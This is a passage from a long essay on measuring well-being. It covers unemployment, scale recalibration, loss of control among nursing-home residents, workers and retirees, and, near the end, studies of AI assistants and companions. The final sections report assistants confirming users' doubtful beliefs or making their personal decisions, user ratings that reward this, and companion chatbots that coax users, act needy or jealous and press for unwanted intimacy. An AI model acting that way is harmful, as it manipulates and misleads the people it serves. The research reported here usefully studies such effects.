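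It is also hard to say how common unemployment must be before it stops hurting. After reunification, East Germany lost many of its state-owned firms, and unemployment became common. Richter, Brähler and colleagues (2020), in *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction*, followed a group of East Germans born in 1973. Half had been unemployed by age 23, and 70% of those still in the study had been by age 43. Even in this group, people who had never been unemployed reported higher life satisfaction than those unemployed once, who generally reported higher satisfaction than those unemployed several times. But the shame of unemployment depends on what people think is normal, and East Germans had grown up in a state where nearly everyone worked.

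### Good days and a bad life

Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but they don't seem to have worse days. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2010) compared the two groups using the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report what they did and how they felt in each. During similar activities, such as eating or watching television, the unemployed felt sadder than people with jobs. But people with jobs spent much of the day working, which most of them enjoyed less than what the unemployed did with the same hours. When Knabe and colleagues weighted each activity by how long it lasted, the two groups felt equally good on average. Hoang and Knabe found in British time-use data that the unemployed enjoyed their days more.

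Hoang and Knabe, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, attribute the contrast to attention. Most unemployed people can enjoy an ordinary day because they aren't thinking about unemployment, but a question about their lives as a whole reminds them of it. The survey itself may strengthen this effect, because the German panel asks about life satisfaction "in conclusion", in an interview that also covers work and income. An unemployed person may have just explained that he has no job.

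If losses keep hurting because people keep noticing them, the losses that interrupt people's days should hurt longest, which fits several cases. A poor family has to think about money every time it shops, traffic noise is harder to ignore than a steady hum because it comes and goes, and pain is by nature hard to ignore. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because noticing a loss hurts only if the person feels that something is wrong. A pensioner also notices that he doesn't work, but he doesn't mind.

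Whatever its cause, the contrast affects what different surveys would detect. Job losses caused by AI would probably lower reported life satisfaction, at least while most people still had jobs. Answers to questions about how people felt yesterday might not change, or might even improve. Someone who concluded from good daily moods that people were coping well without work would be overlooking how those people rated their lives.

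### Scars

Economists also disagree about whether unemployment goes on hurting people after they find a new job, an effect they call scarring. Richter and colleagues appear to show a great deal of it. In 2016 only 2% of the East Germans in their sample were unemployed, yet those who had been unemployed several times were still less satisfied than those who never had been. But the researchers compared different people and did not look at how satisfied each person was before losing a job. People who are less cheerful or less healthy may lose their jobs more often, which could explain some of the difference.

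Hetschko and colleagues identified 258 people who were employed three years before retirement and then became unemployed. While they still had jobs, their average life satisfaction was 6.31, against 7.20 for people who worked until they retired. So most of the gap that a researcher would later have blamed on unemployment already existed. When Hetschko and colleagues compared each person's life satisfaction over time, they found no sign that the last spell of unemployment lowered it after retirement. This doesn't rule out lasting harm from earlier unemployment, which could have lowered people's usual level long before the study's comparison began.

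The best studies of people who went back to work disagree too. Chan and colleagues describe a 2021 American study by Tamkinat Rauf that used updated methods and found reason to doubt that scars exist. Two years later, Andreas Eberl and colleagues used the same methods on German data and found that people's well-being was still lower at least five years after they found work. The two countries may differ, since nobody has shown a mistake in either study.

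Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel suggested in 2011 that past unemployment keeps hurting mostly because people fear it will happen again. People who have been unemployed are more afraid of losing their jobs, and when the researchers held this fear constant, the effect of past unemployment disappeared. This would explain why the harm seems to end at retirement, when people no longer have a job to lose. It also fits the fall in satisfaction among German men years before they became unemployed. Uncertainty could then explain the harm before and after unemployment, while status explains more of the harm during it.

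Poverty may also have lasting effects. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi report, in the abstract of what appears to be an earlier version of their paper, that people who used to be poor are less satisfied even after escaping poverty, and that several consecutive years of poverty do more harm than the same number spread out.

### What the lasting losses have in common

In each of these cases the loss continues, and the person still wants what is missing. Unemployed people want work, and poor people want enough money. People around them usually have these things, which makes the lack hard to forget or accept as normal. A layoff, by contrast, is over in a day, and its effect fades. The loss often hurts less when one of these features goes away, as it did for the Germans who stopped wanting a job when they retired.

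No single explanation covers every case. Severe disability is often permanent, yet it can keep people dissatisfied for ten years, so lasting harm doesn't require uncertainty. Women in the German panel may have got used to long unemployment while men did not, which fits a weaker norm for women to have a job, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Nearly every case involves a loss of control, but the studies don't show that this alone can keep life satisfaction down. Chan and colleagues give loss of control more weight, and regard choice as a main reason why retired people are happier than unemployed people. The psychologist David Fryer, whose work they review, argued that lack of money hurts unemployed people chiefly because it stops them from planning their future. On that view, poverty is itself a loss of control.

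A loss can also keep doing harm after it stops affecting people's survey answers. Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study of people who lost their jobs when plants closed. Their risk of death was 79% higher than expected in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, long after a layoff usually stops affecting life satisfaction. The risk was greater where local unemployment was high, but in Britain, unemployed people feel the loss of work least in such areas.

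## Whether people feel better or only use the scale differently

By the third year after a layoff, men in the German panel rate their lives about as highly as usual. They may feel as good as they did before, or they may feel worse and mean something different by the number. This second possibility, called scale recalibration, could explain part of any recovery described so far, because all of them were measured by people's answers. It could also help keep a national average steady while people feel worse.

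### A feeling, a standard and a number

Suppose a computer program takes over shift planning from a warehouse supervisor, and she rates her life at 4. Five years later the program still plans the shifts, but she rates her life at 6.

Her feeling may have faded, so that what used to annoy her every morning now hardly crosses her mind. Or her standard may have dropped. If she once thought a good job meant running things and now thinks it means regular pay, she really is more satisfied by her new standard. She may also feel as low as ever but mean something different by the number she gives.

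Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe this last possibility with a formula:

LS = (h − k) / d

LS is the answer she gives, and h is how satisfied she really is, measured on the scale she used at the start. The worst life she can imagine is k, and d is a tenth of the distance between the worst and the best. At first her worst life is at 0 and her best at 10, so d is 1 and a satisfaction of 4 gives the answer 4. Then some of her old colleagues lose their jobs altogether, which shows her a worse life than she had pictured, at −2 on her old scale. She also stops imagining that she might run the depot one day, so her best life drops to 8. Her satisfaction is still 4 and d is still 1, but her answer is now (4 + 2) / 1 = 6. Her answer would also rise to 6 if her worst life stayed at 0 and her best dropped to about 6.7, because d would be 0.67 and 4 /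 0.67 is about 6.

Prati and Senik distinguish the hedonic treadmill, in which people's aspirations affect how satisfied they are, from scale recalibration, in which aspirations affect only how people report their satisfaction. Yearly answers look the same in both cases, so researchers need to ask another question. One option is to ask the supervisor today how satisfied she was five years ago.

| What changed | Her satisfaction now, on her original scale | Her answer now | How she now rates her life five years ago |
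|---|---|---|---|
| The feeling faded | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Her standard dropped | 6 | 6 | 4 if she remembers how she felt; 6 if she judges her old situation by today's standard |
| The number changed its meaning | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a woman who once rated her life at 4 is later asked to rate that same period again. If she still says 4, she probably uses the scale as she did before. If she says 6, either she uses the scale differently now or she is judging her old circumstances by a new standard. Richard Easterlin thought people do the latter, so a new rating of the past can't by itself prove that someone's use of the scale has changed.

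### Asking people to rate their past again

George Howard and colleagues introduced this "then-test" in 1979 to study bias in self-reports, and health researchers later adopted it. They use the term "response shift" for any change in how patients translate their quality of life into answers. Such a shift can come from recalibration or from a change in what patients care about.

Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, looked for changes in how people use the satisfaction scale in British panel data, using their reports of whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. Events that lowered people's satisfaction typically moved their scale down too, with particularly strong effects for unemployment and widowhood. When a scale moves down, the same feeling gets a higher number, so ordinary estimates would understate these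 losses.

Prati and Senik's most striking case is Ukraine, where the average rating on the ladder question was the same in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between. In 2023 the Gallup World Poll also asked Ukrainians where they had stood five years earlier, and their average answer was about two steps higher than the rating Ukrainians gave in 2018. If they remembered 2018 correctly, their scale had moved down by about two steps, like the supervisor's, and their real satisfaction had fallen by the same amount. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record according to the raw answers, despite the lockdowns, but after the same correction it was a year of decline.

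If these corrections are right, a national average can miss a severe loss that people feel keenly. But the corrections depend on memory. To measure memory errors, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate that earlier moment again. The second rating was 0.12 points lower on average. Prati and Senik assume the average error stays at 0.12 however long ago the remembered time was. Their earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, gives a reason to doubt that the error is the same in good times and bad. Using data on more than 60,000 adults in four countries, they found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved and unhappy people overstate how much theirs have declined. Ukrainians in wartime could well have remembered 2018 as better than it had seemed then, in which case part of the two-step drop is a memory error.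 Gallup also interviewed different people in the two years.

Over longer periods the method gives implausible results. Applied to American polls from 1959 to 2008, and assuming that only the top of the scale moved, it puts average satisfaction in 2008 at 17.2 on the 0 to 10 scale of 1959. Prati and Senik don't accept this figure. They point out that the raw answers are right only if nobody recalibrates and the corrected ones only if nobody adapts, and they expect the truth to lie in between.

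They also checked whether the corrected scores fit people's lives better. Among 990 people in Britain, changes in the raw score correlated at 0.34 with people's own reports of being more or less satisfied than a year before. For the corrected score, the correlation was as high as 0.60. This is weaker support than it seems, because the corrected score and the reports both rely on people's memory of the past year, so an error of memory would affect both.

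For individual losses, the correction doesn't always go in the direction that Kaiser's results suggest. In German data from the 1980s, becoming unemployed lowered the raw score by 0.84 points. The corrected fall was 0.74 points when Prati and Senik let the scale shift and 0.50 points when they let it stretch. So raw answers may exaggerate some losses and hide others.

Many people report that their scales have changed. Prati and Senik asked the Americans in their survey whether their ideas of the best possible life, a 10 on the scale, and the worst possible life had changed over five years. The best possible life had become better for 42% and worse for 20%. The worst had become worse for 32% and better for 18%. Only 30% said that neither had changed.

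### Questions with the same right answer for everyone

Researchers can also study how people use rating scales by asking everyone to rate the same thing. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) showed 3,358 online workers in the United States a set of grey circles and asked them to rate how dark each one was from 0 to 100. They also asked about the curviness of a line, the size of a region on an invented map, and short descriptions of situations in a person's life, and they call all of these calibration questions. Since everyone saw the same circles, differences between their ratings mostly reflect how they use the scale.

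People who gave high ratings to circles and lines also tended to give somewhat high ratings to their lives. The correlation was only 0.12, but darkness has nothing to do with happiness, so even a weak correlation suggests a general habit of using high numbers. Two numbers describe each person's habits quite well. The shifter is how high their ratings are overall, and the stretcher is how widely they spread them. Benjamin and colleagues tested a correction based on these numbers on people's height, which participants gave in ordinary units and on a 0 to 100 scale. A difference of one standard deviation in actual height went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations on the subjective scale before the correction and 0.85 after it.

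The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varies with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. It also matters for studies that follow people over time, because a fixed-effects estimate removes a habit of giving high numbers only if the habit is stable. When the same people answered again about seven weeks later, only 55% of the variation in the shifter had persisted, compared with 89% for the stretcher.

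Calibration questions about circles would not correct for the supervisor's recalibration, because her idea of the worst possible life has changed but a grey circle looks the same to her as before. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are general habits that apply to all kinds of questions. The rest are specific to a subject, as hers would be. Questions about imaginary lives might detect her recalibration, but people fill in missing details from their own situation, so their ratings also differ for other reasons. Benjamin and colleagues leave the study of adaptation with corrected scores to future work.

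### How patients read health scales

Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson pointed out in 2003 that recalibration could explain some or all of what looks like hedonic adaptation. A patient who has spent months on a ward among sicker people may call her own health a 7 because she has now seen people whose health she would call a 2. If so, she should also give higher health ratings to other illnesses.

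Heather Lacey, Ubel and colleagues tested whether patients only use the scale differently in a 2008 study, which Benjamin and colleagues describe in their review of happiness data. Patients rated quality of life with their own disease higher than people without it did, but they rated quality of life with other diseases the same as everyone else. Patients who had only started giving higher numbers would have rated all the diseases higher, so the result suggests that patients see their own condition differently. This is good evidence that recalibration does not explain the whole gap between patients and outsiders, including the one in the dialysis studies. The test would not detect a change in scale use that patients and healthy people share.

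Studies of spinal cord injury found more recalibration. Prati and Senik cite one in which people used a quality-of-life scale quite differently in the five years after their accident. It inferred this from changes in how closely satisfaction correlated with other parts of life, which could also happen because patients had come to care about different things. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2012) instead compared people's current life satisfaction with their satisfaction before the accident, and also found substantial recalibration. Some of the reported recovery after disability could therefore be recalibration.

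### Whether the scale has stretched

Most old surveys lack memories and calibration questions, so Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses life events to check whether people's use of the scale has changed. If people's idea of the best possible life gets better while their idea of the worst stays the same, each point on the scale covers more happiness, and a loss that once lowered ratings by a full point will lower them by less.

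Harrison used about 650,000 yearly answers from the German panel between 1991 and 2022 to estimate how much life satisfaction changed in the year after each of five events: losing a job, the death of a partner, separation, starting a relationship and moving in together. He compared the effects across five-year periods and averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The average effect fell by about 35%. Losing a job, for example, lowered life satisfaction by roughly 0.6 points at the beginning and 0.3 at the end.

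If events still hurt or pleased people as much as ever, the scale must have stretched by a factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. An average answer of 7.4 today would then equal about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. This could explain the Easterlin paradox, since the stretching would have hidden real gains in happiness.

But a stretched scale should shrink every effect. The effects of unemployment and moving in together clearly shrank, while those of separation and a partner's death did not. Harrison replies that the estimates for bereavement are imprecise, ranging from a 47% fall to a 72% rise, so they could hide a real fall. That is fair, but the result then depends heavily on a few events, and losing a job may actually have become less painful. Rising living standards are the usual explanation for why people would expect more from the best possible life, yet holding income constant did not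 weaken the trend. Harrison admits that both points count against the usual account and treats the 50% correction as a rough upper bound on the effect of stretching.

Harrison's method also can't detect a shift of the whole scale. If both ends moved down together, everyone's answers would rise, but the effects of life events would stay the same size. A country whose people had come to expect less from life in general would therefore pass his test.

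### Whether averages can be ranked at all

Even if everyone kept using the scale in the same way, an average might still mislead. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, say researchers usually assume that the steps between answers are equal, that different people use the scale in the same way, and that each person uses it in the same way over time. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, criticize averaging the answers when we know only their order, not the size of the steps between them.

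Suppose three people all answer 6, and some years later they answer 5, 6 and 9. Their average answer has risen from 6 to 6.7. But if the drop from 6 to 5 takes someone from a tolerable life to a miserable one, while the climb from 6 to 9 makes a smaller difference, then answers of 5, 6 and 9 might stand for feelings worth 0, 4 and 6. Their average feeling would then have fallen from 4 to 3.3. The answers alone don't show whether these values are right or whether each point on the scale is worth the same.

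People who give the same answer can feel differently, which makes the problem worse. Without further assumptions, we can be sure that one group is happier on average only if everyone in it gives a higher answer than everyone in the other group, which never happens in practice. Bond and Lang checked nine well-known areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions. In an earlier version of their paper, they showed that whether the Easterlin paradox exists depends on the shape researchers assume for the distribution of happiness.

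The main reply is that the steps don't have to be exactly even. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the useful question is how close they come, and some evidence suggests they come close. When Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to attach ages to labels from "young" to "old", people spontaneously divided a lifetime into equal stretches of about 15 years. In a Dutch panel, people answered one happiness question on a 1 to 10 scale and another on a 1 to 100 scale. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik found that from the fourth step up, each step on the short scale covered about the same distance on the long one. They argue that reversing a typical finding would take extreme differences between groups. The steps on the long scale might also be uneven, but people would have to distort both scales in the same way to produce this result.

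The broadest check is *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), which used experiments to measure how unevenly people space the steps of the scale, then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Mild unevenness rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but it made comparisons between the sizes of effects unreliable. We can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment lowers life satisfaction, but much less confident about how much extra income would make up for it. The earlier estimates of how much growth could hide a half-point loss have the same weakness.

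Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, suggest comparing medians instead, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however large the steps on the scale are. In the example, the median is 6 in both years, and the person who went from 6 to 5 has no effect on it. Using medians avoids Bond and Lang's objection, but it makes a loss of control harder to detect if it affects fewer than half of the population.

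### Which way the errors push

These errors would distort the measurement of a slow loss of control in different directions.

| Error | Effect on the measured loss |
|---|---|
| The best or worst life people can imagine gets worse | Too small, because the same feeling gets a higher answer |
| The best life people can imagine gets better | Too large, because the same feeling gets a lower answer |
| People remember the past as worse than it was, and researchers use their memories to correct the scale | Too small |
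| Unhappy people remember the past as better than it was, and researchers use their memories to correct the scale | Too large |
| Steps are uneven | Too small if the loss falls on people for whom a step down is especially bad; too large in the opposite case |

If people lost influence while growing richer, two effects could change how they use the scale, and it is hard to say which would be larger. People who had given up hope of having a say might imagine a more modest best life, which would raise their answers. New medicines and luxuries might raise their idea of the best life, which would lower their answers. Prati and Senik's French data suggest that the second effect can be large. Assuming the scale shifted without stretching, it moved up by about 0.12 points a year on average between 2016 and 2023. Ten years at that rate would lower everyone's answers by 1.2 points even if nobody felt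 any worse, and a researcher could easily mistake this for the effect of lost influence.

The table omits lowered standards because they are not a measurement error. If the supervisor has really come to want less from her job, her answer of 6 correctly describes her satisfaction, but a researcher can't learn from it that the program still plans her shifts.

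## Losing control over one's own life

The warehouse supervisor's answer can rise from 4 to 6 while a program still plans her shifts, and the higher score alone doesn't show whether she still minds. Better evidence comes from studies that followed people as their control over their lives changed. Psychologists have given residents of old people's homes some control and recorded what happened when it ended. Economists have studied workers whose say over their jobs shrank, and older people who had to stop working before they wanted to. Most of these losses lowered people's survey answers. Losses that came with good pay, or that people chose, are much harder to find in survey data. If people lose control when they hand decisions to AI systems, many of those losses are of this harder-to-find kind.

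### Plants and visitors in old people's homes

In 1973 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether nursing home residents become frail partly because they have nothing left to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their experiment on two floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut. The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves and could make their own choices, and they each got a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed how much the staff would do for residents, and the nurses watered the plants.

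Residents rated how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 8, a week before the meetings and three weeks after. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The two changes differ by 0.49 points, or about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is nearly as much as German men lose in their first year of unemployment.

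An effect that large from a short speech and a houseplant should make us suspicious. Only 45 residents answered, about half of those on the two floors. The speeches were randomly assigned to floors, but the residents were not, so the experiment is in effect a comparison of two floors. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, a sceptical look at Langer's work, points out that one floor may have had fitter residents or kinder staff. Comparing each floor with itself a month earlier removes some of this problem, but not the possibility that the fourth-floor nurses became more attentive after the speech. Residents whom the administrator has just told to take charge of their lives may also feel obliged to sound cheerful.

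The follow-up made the study famous. Eighteen months later, nurses still gave the fourth-floor residents better ratings, and 7 of 47 had died, against 13 of 44 on the second floor. But Rodin and Langer had miscalculated the z-score, which measures how far a difference lies from what chance would produce. Their published correction cut it from 3.14 to about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The psychologist Christopher Green, whose reanalysis McKelvie forwarded to a mailing list of psychology teachers in 2014, also found no significant difference with a more common test. Hall concludes that there was no effect on mortality, but this goes too far, because half as many deaths in so small a group could be due to either chance or a real effect.

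Even if the effect is real, control may not be its cause. According to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, the psychologist James Coyne suggests that looking after plants or pets may change people's health habits, for example by making them move about more.

Richard Schulz's experiment, published in the same year as Langer and Rodin's, is more useful here because participants later lost the control they had been given. Schulz randomly divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups and sent students to visit three of the groups for about two months. The first group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. The second could not decide but knew in advance when to expect them. The third received unannounced visits, and the fourth received none. The first two groups did better than the others on measures of health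 and mood. The visits stopped when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for three and a half years and found that health and zest for life had fallen steeply in the first two groups but stayed about level in the other two.

The residents who lost their visits were still doing worse years later, although under the treadmill theory they should have felt bad for a while and then gone back to normal. This suggests that taking control away can do more harm than never giving it. However, each group had only ten people. Residents who merely knew when a visit was coming also did as well as those who chose the time, so predictability may have mattered as much as control. The residents who lost their visits also lost a young visitor they had got to know, which would hurt whether or not they had controlled the visits.

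Small experiments like these can't settle how much control matters to old people, but interviews leave little doubt that many of them notice its absence. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* brings together studies in which residents describe having to go to bed at six in the evening, or hearing from staff that they can't need the toilet again so soon. One says, "I can't decide anything for myself." The interviewers were asking about autonomy, so complaints were to be expected, but at least some of these residents still minded their lack of control.

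### Less say at work

The best example of a slow loss of personal control across a whole country comes from British workplaces. The economist Francis Green and his colleagues asked employees how much influence they personally had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and to what standard. Average influence and job satisfaction both fell between the early 1990s and 2001. Green and Nicholas Tsitsianis (2005) found that harder work and declining influence explained the fall in satisfaction, while growing job insecurity, the popular explanation, did not.

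This counts against the idea that surveys cannot detect gradual losses. No single event took away British workers' discretion, and most of them had colleagues in the same position, yet their reported job satisfaction still fell. The evidence has two weaknesses. Work became more intense as workers lost discretion, and the two effects are hard to separate because a manager who sets a faster pace usually also sets the method. Green and Tsitsianis also found a fall in German job satisfaction that they could not explain, so job satisfaction can decline for reasons unrelated to discretion.

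National well-being figures may miss a loss of control at work. The loss showed up in answers to a question about the job, but none of the four well-being questions that the Office for National Statistics now asks is about work. A nurse who resents having to follow a script on every ward round may still give her life as a whole a 7, because she is thinking about her children and her health. Similarly, Australians who became disabled showed much larger and more lasting falls in satisfaction with their health and job prospects than in satisfaction with their lives.

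### Choosing to stop and having to stop

The widest evidence on choice comes from Chan and colleagues, who compare groups without ordinary paid work, including unemployed people, retirees, dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf States. They trace the differences in well-being between these groups to choice, to whether other activities replace what a job provided, and to social norms and safety nets. They picked their studies by judgement and did not pool the results, so their review can show that choice often matters, but not how many points it is worth on a well-being scale.

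Retirement is the clearest case. More than 90% of retired Americans are satisfied with their lives. In one study that Chan and colleagues review, well-being hardly changed for about 70% of people when they retired, declined and then recovered for about 25%, and improved for about 5%. No group had a lasting decline, but the study left out anyone who died within about eight years of retiring.

Between 20% and 30% of workers feel that illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care forced them to retire. In several countries, these people report clearly worse physical and mental well-being than people who retired by choice, even when researchers control for health, income, previous job and other life events. People who retire to spend more time with their families don't show the steep decline in mental health that people who retire under pressure do.

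The share of retirees whose well-being dips and then recovers is about the same as the share who say they were forced to retire. If they were the same people, the effect of forced retirement would show up in surveys for a few years and then disappear. This is a guess, since the review cites no study that checked whether the two groups overlap. Retirees also decide for themselves whether they were "forced", often afterwards. A man who is miserable in retirement may come to remember that his boss pushed him out, and controlling for income won't correct for that.

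Compulsion does not always hurt. Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, even if they had no choice, since they had no job to lose. In one study in the review, mothers' well-being depended on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who worked only because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

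People can also stay satisfied with their lives while their abilities decline. Retirement reduces cognitive ability, as economists established by comparing countries whose pension rules let people stop working at different ages. Later studies confirmed this for Britain and the United States. Yet Americans over 60 rate their lives at 7 or 8 out of 10, much like the national average of 7.7. People who no longer plan, calculate or remember as well as they did have lost some of their practical ability to run their own affairs, and the satisfaction question does not measure this loss. Part of the reason may be that other activities compensate for it. Older volunteers report benefits from as little as an hour a week, and volunteering can replace the purpose that a job gave them, though probably not the mental exercise.

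### Dependence on good terms

Some people give up control and get something good in return. A woman who leaves her job to raise children and lives on her husband's salary may be entirely happy with the arrangement. Chan and colleagues find that her well-being depends mostly on whether she wanted it. But without her own income, she would find it harder to leave the marriage. Research shows that women with their own income are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. Two equally contented wives, one with a salary and one without, would give the same answer in a well-being survey, although only the first could easily leave.

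After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Chan and colleagues attribute this partly to the years that women spent out of paid work. A survey taken ten years earlier would have recorded how a woman felt about her life then, and she may have had no complaints. Husbands who depend fully on their wives' earnings, however, report more psychological discomfort than husbands who earn about as much as their wives, perhaps because people still expect men to provide. So dependence itself can hurt when it breaks a norm, as unemployment does.

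The Gulf States show the same bargain on a national scale. In 2001 most Gulf governments employed over 60% of working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. In Arab countries public employees report more happiness and life satisfaction than private ones because their jobs are secure, well paid and light. Many young citizens preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a government job.

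The price of oil collapsed in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but people used to high public wages did not want the jobs on offer. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed people who objected. Chan and colleagues conclude that people who depend on one provider may lose the ability to cope with change or to leave a bad arrangement. They also think the unusually generous terms may have inflated Gulf citizens' reported well-being.

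Comparing public with private employees is a weaker test of compensated dependence than it looks. It shows who has the better job, but it shows little about how dependence on the state affects everyone in a country, since the private employees' government depends on the same oil. We can say that dependence on generous terms did not make people unhappy, and that their high scores did not prevent a hard fall when the terms changed.

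Chan and colleagues use "agency" both for the freedom to choose one's situation and for the leverage to change it later. Well-being scores change quickly when people lose the freedom to choose, but losing leverage hardly affects the scores until someone needs to use it. Gradual disempowerment would mostly take away leverage.

### AI at work

Few studies have looked at how AI affects workers' well-being over time. The best known, by Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, uses the German panel to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI from 2000 to 2020. In a 2023 version, they reported that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs since about 2015 and more worried about their economic future. In the published 2025 version, which measured exposure differently, they found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health, and slight improvements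 in health, especially among workers without a degree, whose jobs had become less physically demanding. When they used workers' own reports of how much AI they dealt with at work, they again found small declines in life and job satisfaction.

This result is not firm, because it changes with the measure of exposure. Workers who dislike AI may be more likely to say they deal with it a great deal. A forklift driver whose warehouse now runs on software she never sees may have lost as much discretion as anyone, but would not report any exposure to AI. The data also end in 2020, before chatbots were widely used, so they describe the effects of older systems. They do not rule out a modest loss of satisfaction from AI at work, but they show no loss as large as the one from unemployment.

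### Decisions handed to an assistant

People who use a chatbot at home do so by choice, and they hand over decisions to it one message at a time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues tried to measure how this affects people, using 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't true to her own values, or acts against those values. A person can be disempowered in this sense without having less agency. Someone who ends a friendship because an assistant has wrongly persuaded her that her friend is plotting against her acts effectively, but on a false belief. Relying on others does not by itself count as disempowerment. They give the example of navigating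 by the stars, a skill that sailors with satellite navigation can lose without harm.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations that could disempower the user, in which the assistant confirmed doubtful beliefs or made moral judgements or personal decisions on the user's behalf. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

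| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in talk about health or society | About 5% each |
| The same, in software development | Under 1% |
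| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against his or her own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |

The overall rates are low because software development makes up about 40% of the conversations, but they are not low in conversations about people's private lives. The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because the researchers could only count users who revealed what had happened in the same conversation. A man who sends an AI-written message to his ex-wife and regrets it a week later is unlikely to go back and tell the assistant. Some of the users who relied most on Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages.

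Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and across subjects. Conversations in which users had already adopted false beliefs also got a larger share than average. The share was well below average only when users had adopted judgements or taken actions that went against their own values.

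That last result is partly built in, since regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for, and people who regret something tend to press thumbs-down. The contrast between the cases is still informative. Approval fell when people could see their loss, as when they realized that a message had not really been theirs. People who had come to believe something false mostly went on believing it, and they approved.

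Thumbs-ups are limited evidence. Few people press the button, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and it is unknown how the same user would have rated an assistant that had handed the question back. A thumbs-up doesn't measure well-being either, though it resembles a question about how someone feels right now. If companies train their models to earn such ratings, the ratings could also make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 synthetic conversations. They had selected these from 3,600 written by a Claude model as the most likely to lead an assistant to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often replies were disempowering, so at least in this test, the preference model did little to encourage or discourage making people's decisions for them.

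### Companions and wanting more

People want a companion largely for company, so they risk losing control over their time and attachments more than over their decisions. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the pull towards it). A smoker can want a cigarette badly and hardly enjoy it. Someone who wants something more while liking it less loses some control over her choices, even though her day may not feel any worse.

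*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials, with about 3,500 people, that looked for a gap between enjoyment of an AI and attachment to it. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking version less but became more attached to it. Their stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future was also 5.8 percentage points higher than that of people who had talked to a version that avoided relationships. A moderately relationship-seeking model had the strongest effect. The more distress people felt at being parted from the AI, the more they intended to seek such company again.

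A month of regular conversation brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological and social health. A well-being survey of these participants would therefore have found little change in either direction, even though their wish for more went up. The evidence for attachment is mixed, though, because on average people who had talked to the relationship-seeking model were no more likely to say goodbye than people who had talked to the distant one. People who say they will seek companionship also may not do so.

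Commercial companions may put more pressure on users than an experimental chatbot does. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) followed 16 young adults who had dated one, using diaries, interviews and transcripts. The companions rushed the relationship, kept coaxing users to talk, expressed neediness and insisted that they were real. Some became jealous or pressed for sexual intimacy that the user didn't want. The users noticed this behavior, and several disliked it. A loss of control that began as a choice can therefore become one that people complain about if the product pushes too hard.

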